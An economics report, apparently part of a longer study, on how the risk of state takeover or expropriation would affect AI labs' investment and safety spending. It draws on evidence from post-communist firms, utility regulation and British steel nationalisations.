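Four of the five court cases over the former landowners' compensation were still open in 2010, more than twenty years after the government made its offers. If money a year away is worth 5% less than money today, a payment delayed by twenty years without interest is worth about 36% of its face value. The recovery rate (c) for an AI firm's owners therefore depends on how quickly the state pays as well as on the compensation rule.

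### Why profitable firms did not reinvest

Johnson, McMillan and Woodruff (2002), in *Property Rights and Finance*, studied companies instead of households. In 1997 they surveyed about 1,470 private manufacturers in five post-communist countries, none with more than 270 employees. They asked owners whether firms in their industry made unofficial payments for government services or licenses, or paid for "protection". On average, owners who reported none of these reinvested 56% of their profits, and owners who reported all three reinvested 32%.

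| Country | Owners who said firms paid for protection | Profit after tax, as a share of sales | Share of profit reinvested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 8% | 10% | 53% |
| Romania | 1% | 13% | 53% |
| Slovakia | 15% | 6% | 42% |
| Russia | 93% | 21% | 39% |
| Ukraine | 89% | 18% | 30% |

Russian and Ukrainian firms made the highest profits and reinvested the smallest shares of them, so they were not short of money. Access to bank loans made no clear difference to how much firms reinvested. But the five countries differed in much more than bribery. Poland, for example, had gone much further with economic reform in general. A comparison between countries cannot separate the effect of secure ownership from the effects of other reforms made at the same time.

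Johnson and colleagues therefore also compared firms within the same country and industry, and still found a link between reported payments and low reinvestment. This evidence comes mostly from Poland, Slovakia and Romania, because almost every Russian or Ukrainian owner who answered the questions reported all three payments. Insecurity had no measurable effect among businesses split off from state enterprises. The survey could not include people whom insecurity had stopped from starting a business.

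The measure also depends on owners' perceptions. A pessimistic owner might both report more bribery and invest less, even if one did not cause the other. But investment decisions depend on the risk as the owner sees it, which an objective measure might miss.

Higher taxes had only a weak effect on reinvestment. Johnson and colleagues suggest that owners may have minded the secrecy and unpredictability of bribes more than the loss of money, but the comparison between taxes and bribes is uncertain because official tax rates differed only between countries. The result gives some support to Bearer-Friend and Polcz's argument that firms can plan more easily around a tax set by law than around private deals with officials, although no tax in the survey took half of a company's shares.

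There is less evidence about large companies. Kerner and Lawrence reported in 2014 that American multinationals held more fixed capital, such as plants and equipment, in countries that had investment treaties with the United States. These treaties let a foreign investor claim compensation before international arbitrators. The multinationals' other activities differed little between countries with and without treaties. This pattern would be expected if the treaties mainly reassured companies about assets they could not move. But governments often sign such treaties while opening their economies in other ways, so the treaties may not explain the whole difference.

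### Comparisons between countries

Studies of whole countries find the largest effects but are the hardest to interpret. Secure ownership may encourage investment, but countries that grow rich through investment can also afford better courts. Many researchers use commercial analysts' ratings of expropriation risk. These analysts know how each economy has performed and may rate a successful one as safe. Acemoglu and Johnson (2005), in *Unbundling Institutions*, acknowledge that such ratings partly reflect whether expropriation has happened. They prefer a seven-point scale of the legal and political limits on a country's leaders.

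To deal with reverse causation, researchers have used death rates among European settlers in former colonies between 1500 and 1900. Settlers tended to build institutions that limited rulers and protected property in places where they survived. Where many died, colonizers more often set up regimes to extract wealth, which left weaker protections after independence. Investment in the 1990s cannot have caused those deaths, so differences in institutions that go back to settler mortality give a cleaner test of how institutions affect investment, provided that the deaths affected later investment only through institutions.

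In the sample of 51 former colonies, a typical difference in limits on leaders (1.9 points on the scale) raised private investment by about 9% of GDP, compared with an average of only about 12%. The ordinary correlation between the two measures implies a rise of only about 2% of GDP. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute gaps of this kind to errors in measuring institutions, which weaken ordinary correlations. Settler deaths might also be linked to investment in other ways, such as through education, in which case the larger estimate would be too high. Even if the method is sound, the margin of error puts the effect anywhere from about 2% to 16% of GDP.

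The data are also in dispute. The death rates come from Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson's *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001). In a 2012 comment, David Albouy challenged how they had assigned rates to countries.

Acemoglu and Johnson's most useful result here may come from comparing weak courts for private disputes, such as an unpaid debt, with weak limits on rulers. After they accounted for limits on rulers, weak courts had no clear effect on investment. Lenders can protect themselves from weak courts by charging more interest or dealing only with people they trust. As with hold-up, these remedies work less well against a state, because the state itself enforces the contracts.

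Their scale mostly ignores limits on legislatures. A country could get the top score and still pass a law like the Sanders bill.

### Applying the evidence to AI firms

These studies mostly support the prediction that insecure owners invest less in things that pay back slowly and that they cannot take with them. A data center fits that description. The Chinese farmers faced a risk of about 11% a year and cut back on an input that lasted only four or five years, so the threat can affect investment even in projects that don't last decades. If a better model will replace it within a year or so, a trained model is more like chemical fertilizer. Chips fall somewhere in between because a firm can resell them.

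If a lab's owners became more afraid of a takeover, they would therefore probably cut spending on new data centers and long-term research first, and on improving models they could sell soon last. Model weights and staff are harder to compare with the assets in these studies. A state could copy a model's weights without depriving the firm of them, and it could not own the engineers. The value of a lab's spending on people depends on whether they stay, which studies of land and factories can't measure.

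The sizes of these effects, such as the fall in reinvested profits from 56% to 32%, are a poor guide to AI firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic. An American lab starts with far more legal protection than a Ukrainian workshop had in 1997, and it could expect compensation if it were nationalized outright. The difference in protection is smaller for measures such as export orders and procurement bans, which American courts do not ordinarily treat as takings. Acemoglu and Johnson looked for signs that the effect of secure ownership changes as protection improves and found none, but such a change could easily go undetected in their sample of about fifty countries, few of them rich.

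The Buenos Aires study is persuasive evidence of causation because the families could not influence whether they received titles. But an AI lab can affect its own risk of takeover, for example by stopping short of a capability threshold. In the earlier numerical example, a firm invested much less when its own spending raised the risk. Estimates from people who could not change their risk leave out this effect and might understate how much a threshold would deter a lab from investing.

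Competition might lead AI labs to speed up if they expect a rival to trigger an industry-wide takeover, for the reasons in the previous section. The Chinese farmers were not racing one another to a prize, and one family's decision to build a better house did not bring the state closer to taking its neighbors' homes. The evidence that insecure ownership lowers spending on long-lived assets is fairly good, but it does not show whether total spending by AI labs would fall.

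## Utilities and telecoms: investing when the regulator can change the terms

A state can take most of an investment's value without changing who owns the company. Electricity and telephone companies have faced this risk for over a century, because a regulator sets many of their prices and can lower them after the network is built.

### How a price cut works like a seizure

Investors in pipes and power lines are vulnerable to hold-up because these assets last for decades, cannot move and have little use except to serve the customers at the other end. Suppose a power plant costs 100 to build and never wears out, and its investors could earn 10% a year elsewhere. They need 10 a year on top of running costs. The regulator promises 10 but allows only 4 once the plant is running. The company keeps the plant open because 4 a year is better than nothing, and customers save 6 a year. The plant is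 now worth 40 to its owners, the same as if the state had seized it and paid a recovery rate of 40%. A harsher regulator could cut the price to running cost and leave them with nothing.

Investors who were sure of the cut would never build the plant. If they see a 5% chance of it each year, they need to receive 13 a year until it happens to break even, and if they see a 20% chance, they need 22. Customers therefore pay more when investors doubt the regulator's promise, even in the years when the regulator keeps it.

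A company can also protect itself from price cuts by building too little. In *Price cap regulation with limited commitment*, Bouvard and Jullien (2025) model a regulator who cares only about consumers. This regulator gains from cutting the price if the existing network is large enough to serve consumers for a long time without new investment. The operator can prevent the cut by keeping the network small, so that the regulator still needs the operator to invest. The price then stays fair, but some customers who would pay it get no service.

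### Guaranteed returns on past investment

American regulators traditionally let a utility charge enough to cover its running costs and earn a set return on the capital it has invested. For example, a plant entered in the accounts at 100 earns 10% a year for as long as the regulator keeps to both figures. British regulators keep a similar account, the regulated asset base, which they introduced after the privatizations. The economist Dieter Helm notes in *The regulated asset base* that its opening values followed no particular principle. They reflected the prices customers were then paying, which politics had shaped.

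A guarantee of this kind can still be broken. In *The Dynamic Efficiency of Regulatory Constitutions*, Gilbert and Newbery (1994) model a utility that faces unpredictable demand and a regulator who is repeatedly tempted to underpay for past investment. As with the self-enforcing deals described earlier, the fear of losing future investment can stop the regulator from underpaying. Gilbert and Newbery find that a constitutional duty to pay an adequate return on "prudently invested" capital supports efficient investment in more situations than either this fear alone or regulated prices.

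The word "prudently" gives the regulator some discretion. In the 1980s, American state regulators refused to let electric utilities recover large sums from customers, much of it spent on nuclear plants that had gone far over budget. The refusals could have been hold-up, or a fair response to waste. To tell which, Lyon and Mayo (2005), in *Regulatory Opportunism and Investment Behavior*, examined how other utilities in the same states behaved. If a regulator was simply taking money, every utility under it should have become afraid to invest, but the others had less reason to worry if it was punishing one company's mistakes. They found little evidence of opportunism.

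This suggests that a harsh decision need not frighten a whole industry if other companies can see a reason for it that does not apply to them. But utilities, unlike AI labs, usually have a legal duty to serve their customers, so some may have kept investing despite their fears. When the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the effect on other labs' plans would have depended on whether they saw the decision as a response to one company's contract terms or as a warning to any company that refused a demand.

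### Licenses, independent regulators and courts

Britain had no written constitution to protect investors when it privatized British Telecom in 1984, so the company relied on its license for protection. The regulator could change the license only if the company agreed or if a separate body, the Monopolies and Mergers Commission, found that the existing terms harmed the public interest. A regulator who wanted to cut prices sharply in the middle of an agreed period therefore had to convince either the company or the commission.

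*Regulation, Institutions, and Commitment in the British Telecommunications Sector* (Spiller and Vogelsang, 1994) reports that investment jumped even though Britain had little experience of regulating private utilities. Spiller and Vogelsang trace the company's confidence to the British courts' tradition of upholding contracts and to several weaker protections that reinforced one another. The regulator tightened the price limits over time, but they attribute this largely to growing competition and to better cost and demand conditions, so they do not treat it as hold-up. However, they think the protection holds only if changes of government do not last long. A license also does not restrain Parliament. In 1997 a new Labour government imposed a windfall tax of about £5 billion on the privatized utilities without changing any license.

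*The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (Levy and Spiller, 1994) compares privatized telephone companies in Britain, Argentina, Chile, Jamaica and the Philippines. Levy and Spiller found that companies could perform satisfactorily under many regulatory procedures, provided that something restrained officials from acting arbitrarily. On this view, a country should choose safeguards that its institutions can enforce. Investors get little protection from a license if courts do not uphold contracts, or from an independent agency if a minister can overrule it. Five case studies cannot rule out other explanations for the companies' performance, such as differences in wealth or in demand for telephones.

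Larger samples support the general point. Henisz and Zelner (2001), in *The Institutional Environment for Telecommunications Investment*, compared 147 countries from 1960 to 1994 and found that political checks on the executive affected how quickly countries rolled out basic telephone networks. They warn that a forecast based only on income and population can make a bad investment look good, because demand may be growing fast in a country where the government can change the rules at will. Henisz (1999), in *The Institutional Environment for Infrastructure Investment*, reached a similar conclusion about infrastructure more broadly. As with the earlier cross-country comparisons, other differences between countries may explain part of the relationship.

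An independent regulator is meant to stop politicians who face an election from setting prices. Europe had only a few such agencies in the early 1980s, but they had spread across countries and industries by the end of the century. Gilardi (2005), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Capitalism*, finds that governments created them partly to make their promises to investors more credible. Governments also worried that their successors would undo their policies, and an agency outside the ministry made that harder.

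Politics can still influence regulators who are independent of ministers. In many American states, governors appoint public utility commissioners, typically for about four years, while a power line can last more than ten times that long. After Michigan elected a Democratic governor in 2002, the share of Republicans on its commission fell steeply until a Republican won the office back.

### How much investment goes missing

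Lim and Yurukoglu (2018), in *Dynamic Natural Monopoly Regulation*, used these changes in commission membership to study electricity distribution. Commissions with more Republicans allowed higher returns. The utilities they regulated invested more and had fewer power cuts, but also lost more electricity on the way to customers, apparently because the commissioners monitored them less closely.

Lim and Yurukoglu estimated how much investment is lost because regulators cannot commit to future returns. In their model, fitted to data from 1990 to 2011, utilities plan ahead and regulators want low prices but cannot bind themselves. When they simulated regulators who could commit fully, the value of the utilities' capital rose by about 60% and power cuts fell by 18%, according to *Infrastructure investment and regulation*, their summary of the work for Microeconomic Insights. Appointing the most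 conservative regulators achieved roughly half of that improvement.

The 60% figure comes from a simulation, and a different model of how utilities plan could give a different one. But it concerns large companies in a rich country with strong courts, so it applies more closely to American AI firms than the evidence from farms and workshops does. It implies that ordinary doubts about future prices, with no threat to ownership, kept the utilities' capital more than a third below its level under full commitment.

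Illinois made a similar commitment in 2011, when its legislature passed a law that bypassed the usual price-setting process and authorized $2.6 billion of investment by Commonwealth Edison, Chicago's electricity distributor. Investment by Illinois utilities then rose relative to nearby utilities. The law both authorized particular spending and made returns more predictable, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from predictability.

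Telecoms regulators can also order a company to rent its lines to rivals at a regulated price. This is a form of compelled use, since the company keeps the network but loses much of the advantage of building it. Grajek and Röller (2012), in *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries*, studied more than 70 telephone companies in 20 European countries over ten years. They estimate that these rules reduced investment by about €16.4 billion, or almost 23% of the infrastructure. New competitors invested more as a group, but not enough to make up for the established companies' cuts.

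They also found that regulators gave rivals easier access to established companies' networks when those companies invested more, but did not respond this way to investment by the newcomers. Robert Crandall had noticed a similar pattern in the United States, where regulators in 2002 set lower prices for access to the networks of companies that had spent more in the late 1990s. This pattern is consistent with hold-up, although regulators may also have seen a larger network as a greater threat to competition.

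In a simple comparison, Grajek and Röller found no significant effect of the rules on investment, because investment also led to stricter rules. They found that the rules reduced investment only when they isolated rule changes caused by factors outside the industry, such as the government's political outlook and the rules in similar countries. If a government's outlook also affects investment in other ways, the estimate is wrong. Deutsche Telekom, which had an interest in the result, helped to fund the research. The study also measured investment, not welfare, so customers may have gained more from lower prices than they lost from cables that were never built.

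### How companies defend themselves

A utility can make a price cut riskier for the regulator by borrowing. Suppose the owners of the plant that cost 100 borrow 60 of it at 10%, so they owe lenders 6 a year in interest. If the regulator sets prices that leave only 4 a year to pay this, the company goes bankrupt, which may disrupt supply and embarrass the regulator. A regulator who wants to avoid that must set prices that leave at least 6.

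*The Capital Structure of a Regulated Firm* (Spiegel and Spulber, 1994) shows that a company may take on debt to raise its regulated price, but that it still invests too little and now risks bankruptcy. *Capital Structure and Regulation* (Cambini, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2007) found a pattern that fits this theory among 96 European utilities from 1994 to 2005. Companies borrowed more after an independent agency began to regulate them, but only if private investors controlled them. Another possible explanation is that lenders considered private companies safer once ministers no longer set their prices.

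Hold-up can also change what a company builds. Regulated prices tend to follow running costs, so the regulator has a reason to set a low price when a plant is expensive to build but cheap to run. In *The choice of technology and capital structure under rate regulation*, Spiegel (1996) finds that companies respond by choosing plants that cost less to build and more to run than would be best for society.

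### When guarantees lead to too much capital

In 1962 Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson described the opposite danger, that a regulated company invests too much. Suppose a regulator allows a 10% return and the company can raise money at 8%. Every extra $100 of approved capital then earns the owners $2 a year, whether or not customers need it, so the company has reason to prefer expensive equipment to cheaper alternatives. Knowledge Problem's *Regulation and Utility Performance* points out that an American utility earns profit on capital investments but not on tree trimming, even though fallen branches cause many power cuts.

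Guaranteed returns may also keep old plants open. Between 2006 and 2018, 26% of coal-fired capacity closed in American states that had opened power generation to competition, compared with about 17% in states that still regulated it. Other differences between the states, such as the local price of coal, could explain part of the gap.

The same allowed return can lead a company to invest too much or too little, depending on the risk that the regulator will cut it. If the company can raise money at 8% and is certain to earn 10 a year forever, a plant that costs 100 is worth 125 to it, so it will want to build more than customers need. If there is a 5% chance each year that the regulator will permanently cut the payment to 4, the same plant is worth only about 96 and the company will not build it. The regulator could offer a higher return to make up for the risk, but it would have to guess how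 likely investors think a cut is. If it guesses too high, the company will invest in too much capital, as Averch and Johnson predicted.

### Which remedies could work for AI firms

AI firms' assets lose value much faster than power lines do, which gives the firms some protection against a regulator changing the terms. Suppose a network costs 100 to build, and customers value its service at 60 a year above running costs. If the network loses 2% of its capacity each year, a fair price is 12 a year above running costs, with 10 for investors and 2 for replacements. Customers gain the remaining 48 a year. If the regulator instead cuts the price to running costs and the company never invests again, customers gain 60 in the first year and 2% less each year after that.

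| Capacity lost each year | Value to customers if the regulator keeps its promise | Value to customers if it cuts the price |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 480 | 500 |
| 25% | 250 | 171 |

These totals value money a year away at 10% less, in line with what investors require. Cutting the price is worthwhile when the network lasts, but not when it wears out in a few years, because customers soon suffer from the lack of new investment. Bouvard and Jullien find that hold-up disappears from their simplest model if equipment wears out fast enough. A regulator that can change the price repeatedly is more tempted to cut it, because it can raise the price again before the shortage gets serious.

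Chips and AI models belong in the second row, and data center buildings in the first. But the argument assumes that the regulator wants good service in the future. Officials who wanted to slow AI down would not be deterred by the prospect of losing investment. Short-lived assets therefore protect a lab mainly when the government wants more AI.

A license that can be changed only with consent is probably the utilities' remedy that best fits AI firms. The government could set a model's release conditions in advance and agree to change them only with the developer's consent or a separate body's approval. Under such a license, the Commerce Department could not have imposed its June order on Anthropic overnight without explaining its security concern to anyone. But a government would probably insist on an exception for emergencies, and a broad exception would leave the developer about as exposed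 as it was in June. A license would also not stop Congress from passing a levy on the company's shares.

Courts can enforce such terms, but they may be too slow. The appeals court ruled on Anthropic's supply-chain designation more than six months after the Pentagon imposed it. A power line is worth much the same after six months, but a leading AI model may have been overtaken by then. A lab would need a court that could suspend an order within days, or compensation that covered the lost time. An independent agency may also be too slow. American utilities on incentive plans typically go three to five years between formal price reviews, and a lab might release several generations of models in that time.

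Guaranteed returns fit AI labs worst. A utility's customers have nowhere else to go, so the regulator can make them pay for the guarantee. An AI lab's customers could switch to a competitor, so taxpayers would have to cover any shortfall. Officials would also have to decide whether a failed training run had been prudent, and a generous return would reward labs for buying more chips. A guarantee makes more sense for a data center that a company builds at the government's request and only for government use, because the government could otherwise dictate the price.

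Debt might make a lab more vulnerable. A utility's regulator has to consider bankruptcy when it sets a price, but officials who issue an export order may not consider the company's finances. A bankrupt lab would also be cheaper for the state to buy. A lab has more to gain from renting computing power instead of building its own data centers. As in Spiegel's model, its operating costs would be higher, but it would have less to lose if the terms changed. The data center's owner would carry part of the risk and charge the lab for it.

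## British steel: investment through repeated changes of ownership, 1945 to 2026

Since 1945 the British state has nationalized steel companies three times and sold them to private investors twice. For much of the 1950s and 1960s Labour promised to take the industry over and the Conservatives promised not to, so the risk of a takeover rose and fell with elections. Investment in steelworks is also sunk, because a blast furnace lasts for decades and nobody can move it. British steelmakers therefore resemble a company that expects nationalization more closely than farms or power lines do.

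### Two nationalizations and two sales

Labour won the 1945 election with a program that included nationalizing steel, but it dealt with other industries first and introduced a steel bill only in late 1948. The House of Lords opposed the bill so strongly that the government agreed to delay the takeover until after the next election. Labour won that election in February 1950 with a tiny majority, and a state corporation took ownership of 92 companies and their subsidiaries on February 15, 1951.

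The Conservatives won the election of October 1951 and, according to a history of the industry in The Spectator (1959), quickly barred the corporation from reorganizing the companies without a minister's consent. On July 13, 1953, they moved the companies to an agency whose main job was to sell them. The agency sold United Steel in November 1953, the Scottish company Colvilles in January 1955 and the Steel Company of Wales in March 1957. In 1959 it still owned Richard Thomas and Baldwins, one of the six largest producers, along with about a dozen other firms.

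Labour promised at the elections of 1955, 1959 and 1964 to renationalise the steel industry. It won narrowly in 1964 and comfortably in 1966. In 1967 the new British Steel Corporation took over about 90% of the country's steelmaking, according to Tata Steel's *Post-War Rebuilding of the UK Steel Industry*. The 1967 Act revived and amended the 1949 one, according to the *Iron and Steel (Compensation to Employees) Regulations 1968*. The Conservatives had returned the companies to private owners but could not stop a later Parliament from taking them again. A Conservative government sold the corporation in December 1988.

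| Years | Owner of most steelmaking | Prospect of a change | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–51 | Private | Labour in office, with a bill from late 1948 | Companies said in 1949 that they could not borrow |
| 1951–53 | State | Conservatives in office from October 1951, planning to sell | Limits on reorganization |
| 1953–64 | Mostly private after the first large sales | Labour promising to renationalize | Nearly £200 million in 1961, somewhat less in 1962 |
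| 1964–67 | Private | Labour in office | Less than half the 1961 level |
| 1967–88 | State | Little until the 1980s | A £3 billion ten-year plan in 1973, later abandoned |

### Did the threat hold back investment?

The most direct evidence that the threat of nationalisation slowed investment dates from January 1949, while the first bill was before Parliament. Industry spokesmen said that the threat had made it impossible for steel companies to borrow the money they needed to finish their development work, and that companies were hesitating to spend all of their own money. The Gisborne Herald, a New Zealand newspaper, reported this in *Steel Nationalisation Threat Slows Down Expansion Programme* (1949), which summarised a report in the Yorkshire Post.

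The spokesmen described two different problems. Lenders who doubt they will be repaid can stop a project the owners want. Owners who fear a takeover may hold back investment even when they have the cash, as profitable firms in Russia and Ukraine did in the 1990s.

But the industry was fighting the bill and had a strong reason to exaggerate. The government also rationed building materials and controlled new share issues in the late 1940s, so companies might have struggled to raise and spend money even without the bill. The newspaper gives the industry's target for 1953 as 1.75 million tons, almost certainly a misprint for 17.5 million, since Britain was already making about 15 million tons a year. The industry made about 17.6 million tons in 1953, so it seems to have reached its target on time despite the takeover. Output is only a rough guide to investment, though, because companies can also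 increase output by running old plants harder.

By 1961 the companies were investing heavily under a renewed threat of nationalisation. The Minister of Power told the Commons that they spent nearly £200 million on development that year (Hansard, *Commons Chamber*, 1962). He expected them to spend rather less in 1962, but probably still more than in 1960. Labour had lost the 1959 election without dropping its promise, and the next election was due by 1964, so a strip mill started in 1961 would be almost new when Labour next had a chance to take it.

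The threat did not stop investment, but the companies might have invested more without it. In theory the effect should have been small, because the owners could expect compensation. Under the 1949 Act, shareholders had received government stock, in amounts based on stock market prices. Suppose owners in 1961 saw a 30% chance of a takeover and expected to recover 80% of what their investments would have earned. Their expected loss would be 6%, and the firm in the earlier numerical example would invest 88 instead of 100. Without compensation it would invest only 49. In an industry as cyclical as steel, ordinary changes in demand could easily hide a 12% fall in investment.

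### Plans, loans and demand

The 1953 law limited steel companies' freedom to invest. An Iron and Steel Board set maximum prices and could require companies to get its consent before they built new plants. According to The Spectator, the board could refuse consent only if a scheme would seriously harm the industry's efficient development. The board could not make a company build, but if companies would not provide a plant that the country needed, the minister could provide it himself. An owner who held back for fear of a takeover therefore risked having to compete with a new state-owned plant.

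In April 1961 the board published a plan for about 32 million tons of steelmaking capacity by the middle of the decade, enough to meet an expected demand of 29 million tons. Demand was already falling short, and output dropped by more than 2 million tons that year, to just over 22 million, mainly because customers were using up their stocks. According to Tata Steel's figures, the highest output before renationalization was 27 million tonnes, in 1965.

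By the middle of the 1960s, investment had fallen to less than half its 1961 level. The companies had just finished their largest projects and had more capacity than they could use, so investment would probably have fallen steeply even if Labour had dropped its promise to nationalize the industry. The timing would also fit a growing fear of nationalization, since Labour took office in 1964.

Much of the spending in 1961 went on strip mills, which roll steel into thin sheet for products such as cars and cans. The government agreed to lend Colvilles up to £50 million for a strip mill at Ravenscraig in Scotland, and lent £70 million for another at the Spencer Works in Llanwern, Wales. Loans like these weaken the effect of a threatened takeover on investment, because the owners have less of their own money in the project and the state would take over the debt along with the mill.

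The government cut the limit on the Colvilles loan to £45 million in 1961 and then had to restore it. The minister explained in Hansard that poor trade in heavy steel products had reduced the company's ability to finance the mill. An opposition speaker agreed that Colvilles could hardly have raised the money itself while the industry was working at about 60% of capacity. The opposition speaker had an obvious reason not to blame Labour's own policy, but the Conservative minister who gave the same explanation did not.

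The Spencer Works belonged to Richard Thomas and Baldwins, the large company that the state had never sold. Comparing that company with the privately owned Colvilles gives a rough test of whether the threat of nationalization held back investment. Both companies built a strip mill in the same years, and both relied on government loans. If fear of nationalization had been the main obstacle for private companies, the state-owned company should have invested much more freely. Fear of a takeover therefore looks less important than demand and access to public money.

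Two companies are too few to settle the question, especially as neither made its decision alone. In 1958 the government split what might have been a single new mill between Wales and Scotland, largely for the sake of jobs. Richard Thomas and Baldwins also faced uncertainty about its ownership, because the agency that held its shares was legally required to sell them.

### The state's expansion plan

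After 1967 the corporation had no private shareholders who might fear a takeover, and its managers and government ministers went on to invest too much. In 1973 the government approved a ten-year plan to spend £3 billion and raise the corporation's capacity to between 36 and 38 million tonnes by the early to mid-1980s, although British output had never gone much above 28 million.

The plan called for an average of £300 million a year, slightly less in real terms than private companies had spent in 1961, their best year, while under threat of nationalization. They spent £200 million that year, worth about £340 million in 1972 because consumer prices had risen by about 70%. The state, however, meant to keep up its spending for a decade, and it based the plan on a forecast of demand that proved far too high.

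Steel demand slumped after oil prices rose in 1973 and 1974. The corporation had too few orders to run its new plants at full capacity, and the Labour government that took office in 1974 postponed many of the planned closures of old ones. The corporation lost about £1.8 billion in the year to March 1980. Britain produced only about 11 million tonnes of steel in 1980, a year with a three-month strike.

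Some of the people affected had foreseen the closures. In a debate in December 1971, the MP for Shotton in north Wales worried that large-scale state investment would go to a few very large works elsewhere (Hansard, 1971). The corporation ended steelmaking at Shotton in 1980. Ravenscraig, which the government had backed with its £50 million loan, closed in 1992 under private ownership.

The plan's failure also affects how to judge the private owners. Their low spending in the mid-1960s was not underinvestment if the industry already had too much capacity. A government worried about the effect of a takeover threat on AI investment would have the same difficulty interpreting a fall in spending, which could mean either that firms were afraid or that they had stopped building data centers nobody needed.

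### From state direction to state ownership

Today's British Steel is only part of the old corporation, and its main works is at Scunthorpe in northern England. It passed through several owners before collapsing in 2019. Jingye, a privately owned Chinese steelmaker, bought it in March 2020 for about £53 million, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese owner of British Steel seeks compensation after state takeover* (2026). In a company statement reported by the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, Jingye says it returned British Steel to profit within a year and then invested substantial funds in upgrading aging equipment (*China's Jingye Group demands full compensation from UK over British Steel nationalization*, 2026).

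In March 2025 Jingye put its total investment at more than £1.2 billion and its losses at about £700,000 a day. It was considering closing the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, the last in the country that made steel from raw materials. Hansard's *House of Commons* (2025) records that Parliament met on Saturday, April 12, to debate a bill that would let the government secure the "continued and safe use" of a steel company's assets. A minister later recalled that coal was short at the time and that shipments already on their way might have gone elsewhere.

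The government took operational control that month. This was compelled use, because Jingye kept its shares but could no longer decide whether to close the furnaces. State control without ownership lasted fifteen months and was expensive. The Conservative peer Lord Redwood said he understood the losses to be at least £500 million a year.

Meanwhile the government and Jingye tried to agree on a sale or an aid package, and each blames the other for the failure. According to Westminster Brief's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill*, the government said it could not reach a deal that used taxpayers' money responsibly. Industrial Info Resources' *U.K. Nationalizes British Steel, Angers China* reports that Jingye rejected an offer similar to the £500 million rescue package Tata Steel received in 2023. Jingye says the government was willing to pay almost nothing.

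The Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act became law on July 15, 2026, and the government used it to take ownership of British Steel the next day. It did so outside working hours and before showing Parliament the regulations. Westminster Brief's *British Steel* (2026) reports that a minister attributed this to the commercial and diplomatic sensitivity of the transfer.

### How the 2026 Act values the company

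The Act leaves it to an independent valuer to decide what compensation, if any, the former owner should receive, under regulations that ministers make. In the Commons debate of June 9, published by Parallel Parliament (2026), a minister said that the government would stand by the valuation and not interfere with it. MPs voted 287 to 157 against limiting compensation and financial aid to £500 million unless the Commons approved more.

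Environmental and health and safety liabilities could lower the figure. Amendments from the House of Lords require the valuer to take account of them, according to Westminster Brief. Cleaning up an old steelworks can be very expensive. But the minister told MPs that most of those costs should not fall due while steelmaking continues, and that the valuer should allow for this too. Pensions should have little effect, because British Steel's scheme pays them from an existing fund.

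The minister also expected the valuer to consider trade and regulation, as in any valuation of a business. The government introduced 50% tariffs on some steel imports in 2026, which should make a British steelmaker more valuable. The government's own policies therefore affect how much compensation it has to pay. If officials imposed an export order or a ban on government contracts on an AI lab shortly before a takeover, they would reduce the lab's value, and so its owners' compensation, unless the law required the valuer to ignore the measure.

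A minister said that the government had modeled the bill on the Banking Act, which deals with failing banks (Parallel Parliament, *All 3 Chris McDonald contributions to the Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill 2026-27*, 2026). When the state nationalized Northern Rock in 2008, under an earlier law, the valuer had to assume that state support had ended and concluded that the shares were worth nothing. A similar assumption would leave Jingye with little or nothing, since British Steel depended on public money by the time the state took it. The minister who announced the takeover said that compensation "could be nil".

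In June, before it lost its shares, Jingye began consultations under an investment treaty between Britain and China. On July 13 it demanded "prompt, adequate and effective" compensation (Mining Weekly, *Jingye Steel demands full compensation for British Steel takeover*, 2026). After the takeover it reserved the right to go to international arbitration (South China Morning Post, *Chinese company demands compensation from UK over British Steel nationalisation*, 2026). It repeated its demand on August 25 (Arnoldi, *Chinese steelmaker Jingye warns UK government may deter more international investment*, 2026).

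The government planned to appoint the valuer through regulations in the autumn. In September, the UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026* page listed two regulations on transferring British Steel's property and none on compensation. The process for deciding Jingye's compensation had not formally started at that point.

### Rescue and seizure

Jingye wants payment for all the losses from its investment, starting from what it spent, but the valuer will presumably assess what the company was worth. If British Steel would have closed without state intervention, its shares may have been worth nothing, however much Jingye had put in. Receiving nothing would then leave Jingye no worse off than closure would have.

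The valuation could depend on its date. From April 2025 British Steel made its losses under state control, and Jingye says the government's actions damaged the business. A valuer might find a weaker company in July 2026 than the one Jingye was running fifteen months earlier. But Jingye had said that the earlier company was losing about £250 million a year.

The rescue of a failing firm threatens other investors much less than the seizure of a successful one. In the earlier example, a firm invested 49 in a project with a 30% chance of failing. If the state takes over only failed projects and pays nothing for them, the firm still invests 49, because its owners would have got nothing from a failed project anyway. If there is also a 30% chance that the state will seize a successful project without payment, investment falls to 24.

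The government has tried to persuade investors that its takeover of British Steel was a rescue. It said that the decision had nothing to do with Jingye's nationality and that it had no plans to acquire any other steel company, according to Westminster Brief. If other companies accept that explanation, they may be no more alarmed than the American utilities seem to have been in the 1980s. Jingye says that the takeover has alarmed international investors, but it has an interest in saying so. Opposition MPs proposed requiring ministers to report every six months on how nationalization was affecting foreign investment, but the Commons did not adopt the proposal.

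Investors value the leading AI labs highly, so the postwar nationalizations are a better guide to a takeover of one today than the 2026 nationalization is. The postwar owners had years of warning and could expect payment. More than five years passed between Labour's victory in 1945 and the first takeover, long enough for most of an AI lab's chips to wear out or become obsolete. A lab that expected as much notice would have little reason to cut its spending on chips, though it might hesitate to build a new data center. The owners of British Steel, by contrast, lost control of their company within days. An AI lab's owners could lose control as suddenly if the lab ran out of money while the military or other essential services depended on its models.

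## What happens to safety spending

Safety spending is the money, staff and computing power that a firm uses to make its AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. A firm that expects a takeover may cut safety spending more sharply than total investment, because much of the benefit comes late and is hard for buyers and courts to value. But if the firm expects officials to step in after an accident, safety spending also helps the owners keep the firm, so they may spend more on it.

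### Why safety can fall faster than other spending

Suppose a dollar of safety work returns $0.40 to the owners before the firm reaches a takeover threshold and $0.80 after it. The early return might come from customers who want a chatbot that gives no dangerous advice, and the later return from selling far more capable systems without a disaster. With no risk of takeover, the dollar returns $1.20 and the owners spend it. If there is a 30% chance that the state takes the firm at the threshold and pays nothing for the safety work, they expect $0.40 + 0.7 × $0.80 = $0.96, which is less than the dollar they would spend, so they don't fund the work.

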